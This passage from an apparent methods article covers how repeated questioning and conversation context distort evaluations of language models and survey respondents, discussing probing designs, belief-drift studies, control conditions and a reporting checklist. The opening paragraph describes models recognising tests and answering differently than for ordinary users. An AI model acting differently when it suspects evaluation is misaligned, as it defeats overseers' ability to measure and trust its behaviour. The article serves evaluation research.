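If a model already suspects a test at the first question, it can't learn much more about the purpose from further questions. Its answers may then stay the same throughout the conversation and still differ from those it gives ordinary users. As models get better at recognising tests, adding questions could affect their answers less, even as those answers become less representative of normal use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a related warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that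 readers should interpret that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

### Telling recognition from consistency

Recognising a test can have the same effect on answers as pressure to be consistent with an earlier one. If a model reports that it rarely gets irritated and repeats this after 20 more questions, it may be sticking to its first answer or trying to do well on what it now recognises as a personality test. To separate the two, a researcher can vary the number of unrelated test-like questions while keeping earlier exchanges about the target question the same.

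Suppose the target is "I get irritated easily", which the model rates from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree). Some conversations open with this item and a committed answer of 4, some with the item and a committed answer of 2, and the rest with an ordinary request. Eight more turns follow before the researcher asks the target question. In half of the conversations, these turns are test-like questions on other subjects, such as puzzles about rotating shapes. In the other half, they are ordinary requests of about the same length. The average ratings might look like this (the numbers are invented):

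| Earlier answer to the target | After eight ordinary requests | After eight test-like questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

The test-like questions lower the rating by 0.6 in every row, including the one with no earlier answer to repeat, as we would expect if the model recognises a test. Changing the earlier answer from 2 to 4 raises the rating by 1.0 in both columns, which is the influence of the committed answer. If the gap between the last two rows were wider after the test-like questions, recognising a test might also be making the model more consistent, perhaps because personality tests often repeat items to catch careless respondents.

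If the answers to the test-like questions were all low numbers, the model might continue the pattern, so the researcher should script a balanced set or use questions with a different kind of answer. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for a guessing game, in which every game has five yes-or-no questions with scripted answers. Two questions narrow down the options, and three are fillers that keep all games the same length. The researchers take their measurements in copies of the game that branch off at six fixed points.

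The researcher should also check whether the test-like questions make the model more likely to recognise a test, by making a copy of the conversation, asking the model there what the conversation seems to be for, and then discarding the copy. A further group could get eight ordinary requests and an announcement that this is a personality test. If recognition caused the fall of 0.6, the announcement should also lower the rating. If it doesn't, the cause is more likely to be something else about the test-like questions, such as their format.

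The same design works with people if the researcher randomly assigns them to the six conditions. The ordinary tasks should then take as long as the test-like questions and be about as demanding, so that both groups have the same chance to forget their first answer.

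## Designing evaluations that ask more than once

An evaluator who wants to know whether a chatbot supports rent control might be interested in any of three things: the stance it reports when asked in a new conversation, the stance it would report if a user asked after half an hour of talk about housing, or whether its answer stays the same when a user keeps coming back to the question. Each needs a different way of asking, because a model can support rent control in the first case, oppose it in the second and waver in the third, and all three results can be correct.

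| What the evaluator wants | Where to ask | What the answer can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The stance when asked alone | A new conversation for every question (fresh-context probing) | The effect of a conversation |
| The stance at some point in a conversation | A copy of the conversation, discarded after the answer (branched probing) | The effect of having been asked before |
| Stability under repeated asking | The conversation itself, where every question and answer stays (inline probing) | What the model would have said without the earlier questions |

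Fresh-context probing is the simplest method, and most benchmarks use it. Inline probing is the right choice when the evaluator is studying reactivity or when repeated questions are part of normal use. If patients tend to ask a medical chatbot the same thing three times, its developer needs to know the third answer it gives with the first two still in context. Similarly, some agents have to state their confidence after every step of a task, so their earlier statements are always in context. A branched probe that left those statements out would measure a situation that never occurs. To measure the effect of asking, the evaluator compares conversations that contained the question earlier with conversations that did not.

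*ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used branched probing to study how models' manner changes during long programming sessions. For example, a model may say in a new chat that it has no preferences, but name Python as its favourite language after hours of debugging. The researchers collected 57 real sessions, copied them at various points, asked the copies short unrelated questions and then discarded the copies. In the session they studied most closely, they asked 25 questions at each of 12 points. If they had asked inline, the model would have had 275 earlier questions in its context by the last point, most of them about itself, and any change in its manner could have come from those questions as easily as from the programming.

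They also asked the same questions after meaningless filler text with the same length and number of turns. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual manner of an assistant. The measure of drift was

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session.

The gap was at least 0.30 points in 17 of 23 models. Length alone can't explain the gap, because the filler was just as long. But Ding and colleagues found similar shifts after shuffled sessions and after sessions on unrelated projects, so the gap seems to reflect programming work in general more than anything particular to one session.

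Branched probing takes more compute because the model has to process the whole conversation again for every copy, unless the software can store that processing and reuse it. If the model can edit files or send messages, the evaluator must also copy the files and block the messages, or the probe may interfere with the real task. Copying keeps the question from affecting later turns of the original conversation, but the question can still change the state it is meant to measure.

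### Ten rounds of discussion

Jiayi Geng and colleagues ran a 2025 study, which Geng describes in AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026). They recorded a model's beliefs, had it talk or read at length, and recorded its beliefs again. In the discussion tasks, GPT-5 chose between opposing statements about moral dilemmas and about requests that raised safety concerns. It then discussed them for ten rounds with another model that started from the opposite view. Afterwards, 54.7 percent of its stated beliefs had shifted.

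In the reading tasks, models took sides on 51 political topics, read and summarised a political text, and took sides again. Grok 4 changed its answers on an average of 27.2 percent of topics across 14 texts by writers from Edmund Burke to Karl Marx.

Geng's article doesn't specify whether the first belief question and its answer stayed in the context. If they did, this was inline probing, and the second answer reflects both the discussion and the model's commitment to its first answer, which may have limited the change. If the researchers asked the first question in a separate conversation, they avoided that problem, and the 54.7 percent figure comes from comparing a stance in a fresh context with a stance after a long exchange. Even then, GPT-5 had been stating its own views for ten rounds, so its context contained many of its earlier statements.

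In either case, the study lacks a comparison with conversations of the same length about something else, with the belief questions asked in the same places. If 20 percent of answers changed after ten rounds about gardening, discussing the dilemma would account for about 35 of the 54.7 points. If the first question stayed in the context, the study would also need conversations without it, because the gardening conversations would also contain the model's first answer and couldn't show how much committing to it matters.

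Some answers would also change at random even if the model read nothing, yet one of the study's tests for the reading tasks compares the proportion of shifted answers with zero. A model that gives its usual answer 84 percent of the time will contradict itself in about 27 percent of pairs of fresh conversations, which matches the shift reported for Grok 4. Random variation is a less likely explanation for GPT-5's 54.7 percent, because two independent answers to the same two-way question disagree at most half the time on average.

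The direction of the changes is more informative than their number. Geng reports that models moved toward conservative positions after reading conservative texts and toward progressive ones after reading progressive texts. Grok 4's detailed results support the first claim much better than the second. After conservative texts, its chosen side changed on 34 percent of topics, and its average shift on a separate 0-to-100 agreement scale was about 37 percent. After progressive texts, its side still changed on 20 percent of topics, but its average shift on the agreement scale was almost zero. Either random variation or real changes in opposite directions on different topics would produce that pattern. The models also leaned progressive at the start, so they had less room to move further that way.

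To find out which parts of the texts mattered, the researchers masked the sentences most closely related to each topic. On a set of ten topics, Grok 4's beliefs shifted 90 percent of the time after it read the full conservative texts, and just as often with the 200 most relevant sentences masked. The researchers conclude that a text's broader framing matters more than its information on the topic. They may be right, but masking wouldn't remove an effect of reading any long text or of being asked twice. Giving the model an equally long book about geology would help rule out these effects.

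The researchers in the study also measured beliefs through actions, which is useful because it doesn't repeat the question. In one task, the model works at a border checkpoint and has to approve or deny entry to a traveller whose documents are missing. A denial counts as support for stricter immigration controls. Such tasks keep a remembered answer from influencing the response, but a model might deny entry simply because the rules require documents. Geng reports that stated beliefs and actions can diverge after a long context. This could mean that only the report changed, or that the two measures never measured the same belief.

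### Separating the conversation from the question

Crossing the two factors can separate the effect of a conversation from the effect of asking. This is Solomon's design with a conversation as the treatment. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns conversations to a neutral chat about housing or a chat in which the user argues for rent control. In half of each group, she asks the model at the start whether it agrees that the city should cap rents. She asks everyone at the end. The shares that finally agree might be (the numbers are invented):

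| | Never asked before | Asked at the start |
|---|---|---|
| After the neutral chat | 40% | 44% |
| After the persuasive chat | 55% | 48% |
| Effect of persuasion | 15 points | 4 points |

Persuasion raises agreement by 15 points without an initial question and by 4 points with one. Asking the initial question raises later agreement by 4 points after the neutral chat and lowers it by 7 points after the persuasive chat. Averaged over the two chats, asking seems to have almost no effect (−1.5 points), even though it reduces the effect of persuasion by 11 points.

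Which effect to report depends on how people use the model. The left column applies to users who give a chatbot their arguments before first asking its opinion, and the right column applies to users who ask, dislike the answer, argue and ask again.

A simple before-and-after comparison would give neither figure. Suppose 40 percent of models' first answers agree, the same as after the neutral chat without earlier asking. An evaluator who asks inline before and after the persuasive chat would see agreement rise from 40 to 48 percent and report an effect of 8 points, but half of that rise also occurs after the neutral chat. Branched probing would give the correct figure of 15 points here, but only because the neutral chat leaves agreement at 40 percent. If 35 percent agreed in a fresh context, the evaluator would attribute 20 points to the arguments, although any chat about housing would have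 added 5 of them.

The design needs many conversations, but running them with a model is affordable. About 170 conversations in each of the two groups are enough to detect the 15-point effect four times out of five. Detecting the 11-point difference between the two effects takes about 640 in each of the four groups, or more than 2,500 in all.

A second model often plays the user in such experiments. If its context includes the chatbot's initial answer opposing rent control, it may choose better arguments, and the two persuasive groups will then differ in more than the earlier question. The evaluator can avoid this by hiding the first exchange from the simulated user or by writing the user's messages in advance. If the chatbot generates its own replies between the two questions, the comparison captures the full effect of the first question, including any effect on those replies. Using identical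 scripted replies isolates the direct influence of the earlier question and answer, but the script may include text the chatbot would never have written.

### What the safeguards cost

Randomising the order of questions prevents one question from always influencing the same neighbouring question. But an evaluator who wants the stance a respondent gives when asked a question alone should use only the answers to questions asked first, not the average over orders. This means discarding most of the data or starting a new conversation for every question. Swapping the answer labels requires less extra data collection. Testing both labellings of every question doubles the number of runs, and it would have exposed the preference for a letter that Kang found in Qwen3-4B. The evaluator should examine the results for each labelling separately before averaging them.

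Paraphrases show whether a stance depends on the exact wording. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (Haller, Vamvas and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a paraphrase flipped Llama 3.1 8B's answer from no to yes. One version of the question said that innocent people need not fear state security measures, and the other said that someone who has committed no crime need not be anxious about them. These mean nearly the same thing, but paraphrases can drift in meaning, so somebody has to check them. Using a paraphrase for the second question also makes it harder for the model to copy its first answer, but it introduces a confound. If 60 percent agree with one wording and 40 percent with the other, asking them in the same order every time will produce what looks like a 20-point change of mind. The evaluator should therefore randomise which wording comes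 first.

A change in the prompt can also improve one result while making another worse. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, had three models predict how 340 Americans had answered questions about vaccines. On one question, a formal prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.6's predictions match individual people's answers better but the overall distribution of answers less well. Checking a prompt against one of these targets therefore doesn't establish how well it does on the other.

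Repeated independent runs measure random variation. Huang and Lee ran each prompt ten times and calculated a reliability score, where 1 means perfect agreement between runs and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On vaccine safety, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.97 and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60. A change between two single answers is therefore much weaker evidence of a real change in GPT-5.4-mini than in Claude. But a high score does not show that the answers are accurate. Claude consistently predicted that about a third of the respondents would disagree that vaccines are safe, when only 4 percent had.

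Some researchers avoid random variation by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks each word, to zero. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), models chose a secret target in a guessing game, and the researchers counted how often the target had changed by the end. At a temperature of zero, such a change can't be due to randomness in the replies of the model with the secret. But some reasoning models did not allow this setting, so randomness may explain some of their drift. A temperature of zero also hides how close a decision was.

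Running the same questions more often helps only up to a point, because a conversation affects some stances more than others. Suppose the true effect of a persuasive chat varies between questions with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the model is fairly evenly divided on each question. These are the standard errors of the average effect:

| Questions | Runs per question in each group | Standard error |
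|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 5.5 points |
| 30 | 100 | 3.9 points |
| 300 | 10 | 1.7 points |

The last two rows need the same number of conversations, but spreading them over more questions cuts the error by more than half. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly recommends using more questions, rather than a better scoring model, to detect changes in models after release. Most of the noise came from the models' own randomness and little from the scoring model. The paper also suggests that anyone who finds no drift should state how large a drift the test could have missed.

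In that study, a few hundred tokens of reasoning before the answer hid most of the drift, so the researchers recommend testing models with reasoning both on and off. They studied only two small open models, and reasoning may hide less of the drift in larger ones. A single overall score would also have hidden the drift, because it affected only certain dimensions of behaviour.

Survey researchers use filler items in the hope that respondents will forget their first answer, although Jordan and colleagues found little benefit from this in short surveys. With a model, filler can make two conversations equally long and make the purpose of the evaluation less obvious. The choice of filler depends on which explanation the evaluator wants to rule out. Meaningless text controls for length, while a real conversation on another subject also controls for the effect of having a conversation. Real filler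 has effects of its own, as the unrelated programming sessions in Ding and colleagues' study show, so it is worth including some conversations without filler.

When the treatment is a user's objection, the equivalent control replays the conversation without it, as in Huang and Zhang. This requires at least one extra run per objection, and the control's request for a final answer must not hint at doubt.

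Testing every combination of these safeguards takes many conversations. Four groups, two orders, two labellings, five paraphrases and ten runs make 800 conversations for one question and 80,000 for a hundred questions. An evaluator can instead draw the order, labels and wording at random for each conversation. With ten conversations per group, a hundred questions then need 4,000 conversations, and about half of them still use each labelling. The estimate of the average effect across questions will be less precise but still useful. Estimates for a single question, or for a rare combination of wording and order, will be too noisy to interpret.

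### Remedies that change what is measured

Haller and colleagues propose giving the model more context to make its answers more stable. They use the responses of 192 members of the Swiss parliament to a questionnaire for voters. Each prompt contains 60 political questions with one politician's answers, written as though they were the model's own replies, followed by a question about values for the model to answer. The researchers repeat this for every politician and average the results. They report that the answers depend less on the wording of the final question than without the examples.

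The 60 committed answers strongly influence the next one, which is why the researchers average over many politicians. Their measure of bias is

bias = average predicted chance of a yes − share of politicians who said yes.

If the model predicts a yes with an average probability of 60 percent and 50 percent of the politicians said yes, its bias is +10 percentage points. This usefully measures how the model's predictions differ from a known population, and it is more stable than asking the model for its opinion directly. But it doesn't measure the stance in the model's answer when a user asks for its opinion, so it can't replace the direct question for an evaluator who wants to know that stance.

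Stable answers can also be a bad sign. The base version of OLMo 7B answered no to every question for every politician, so its answers were stable but carried no information about the questions. Reporting how often a model correctly predicts each politician's answer helps catch such failures. Llama 3.1 70B was right 84 percent of the time after instruction tuning, compared with 62 percent for always guessing the more common answer.

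Another proposed remedy is to ask for several estimates at once and average them. People's errors sometimes partly cancel when they estimate the same quantity more than once. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested whether this also happens in models. In one example, a model estimated the chance that a keen hiker and birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. Its single estimate was 2 percent. When prompted for five estimates with weights, it gave 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 percent, with a weighted average of 1.9 percent.

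When a model writes five numbers in one reply, the earlier numbers are in its context as it generates each later one, so they aren't independent in the way that answers from five fresh conversations would be. Their spread may reflect the model's estimate of a plausible range, but measuring random variation requires repeated runs.

The effect on accuracy differed between models. In one task, Jhang told the model how a situation had turned out and then asked how likely that outcome was, so the right answer was 100 percent. Asking for five estimates raised the average error by about 10 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and lowered it by about 4 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. The increase in gpt-oss-120b was the only result among 45 preregistered tests in the first part of the study that clearly exceeded the smallest effect Jhang had decided in advance would matter.

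A later experiment separated the effect of asking the model for weights from the effect of using them. Asking the model to attach weights to its five estimates increased three measures of error by 2 to 4 points. Whether the average then used or ignored those weights changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. The request itself had altered the estimates, so a method meant to reduce measurement error introduced measurement reactivity.

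### When the respondents are people

With people, researchers have to use randomly chosen groups instead of copies. *Reducing bias in trials due to reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021), from a British project called MERIT, gives 14 recommendations for health trials. The project's full report, *Reducing bias in trials from reactions to measurement* (French, Miles and colleagues, 2021), describes how 40 experts helped to set the scope of the recommendations and a workshop worked out their content. The evidence is limited because few good studies have measured reactivity, and some of the advice rests on expert judgment. French and colleagues expect the bias to be small in many trials, and they sensibly want researchers to weigh it against more serious problems.

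The simplest recommendation is to measure every group in the same way, at the same times and in the same setting. If only the treated group in an alcohol trial keeps a daily drinking diary, the trial tests the treatment and the diary together. But equal measurement is not always enough. In a trial of an exercise programme, pedometers may encourage people in both groups to walk more. If the programme also works by making people keep track of their steps, the control group has received part of the treatment, and the programme will look less effective than it is.

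Researchers can sometimes hide the measurement. Pedometers increased physical activity when participants could read them, but not when they were sealed and participants believed they were "posture monitors". Because this withholds information from participants, French and colleagues advise researchers to justify it in their ethics application and tell participants as soon as possible. Existing medical records are better when they contain the outcome, because participants don't have to do anything extra.

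Measurement deserves particular attention when it takes up more of a participant's time than the treatment does. A trial of a five-minute conversation about diet might begin with a 40-minute interview on the same subject. Researchers can shorten such interviews by asking only a random subset of people the questions that test how the treatment works. French and colleagues point out that a treatment should affect the attitude it directly targets more than the final behaviour, so researchers can detect that effect with a smaller sample. If the effect on the attitude is twice as large, a quarter of the participants is enough.

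The first one or two readings are especially reactive for some measurements, such as blood pressure, self-reported anxiety and step counts. Some researchers therefore take several readings before the treatment and discard the first. This suits a device that people soon get used to, but it would be a poor choice for measuring political attitudes, because an extra question gives people another answer to remember and another reason to think about the subject.

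Leaving some people unmeasured at first is the surest way to find out how much an earlier measurement matters. French and colleagues reserve the full Solomon design for trials with several warning signs, including repeated self-reports, a short follow-up, an outcome with strong social norms, and results that participants can see. A less demanding option is to let a random subset of participants skip the first measurement. One small subset will usually give an imprecise estimate, but researchers can combine the results of many trials.

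Very large trials can use a post-only design, which measures people only at the end but gives less precise estimates. If people's first and last answers correlate at 0.7, a trial without the first answer needs about twice as many participants for the same precision. When records can't supply the outcome, as with an attitude, even the "unmeasured" group has to answer once at the end. Researchers can then learn how much the earlier questions changed the final answer, but not what anyone in that group thought at the start.

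### A reporting checklist

Readers can judge an evaluation that asks more than once if its authors report the following:

- Which stance they wanted to measure: alone, at a point in a conversation, or under repeated asking.
- Everything in the context at each question, including whether earlier answers stayed there and who wrote them. For people, list the earlier interviews and the time between them.
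- The exact wording of every question and follow-up.
- How often answers change between independent runs, or after a neutral repeat if the first answer stays in the context.
- The control conversation's length and subject, and where the belief questions came in it.
- Separate results for each order, labelling and paraphrase, and the share of questions on which the model was saturated.
- The number of questions, conversations and runs, each counted separately.
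- The model version, the temperature and whether reasoning was on.
- For people, how many in each group dropped out, and whether any group skipped the earlier measurement.
- If asking seemed to make no difference, the largest difference the study could have missed.
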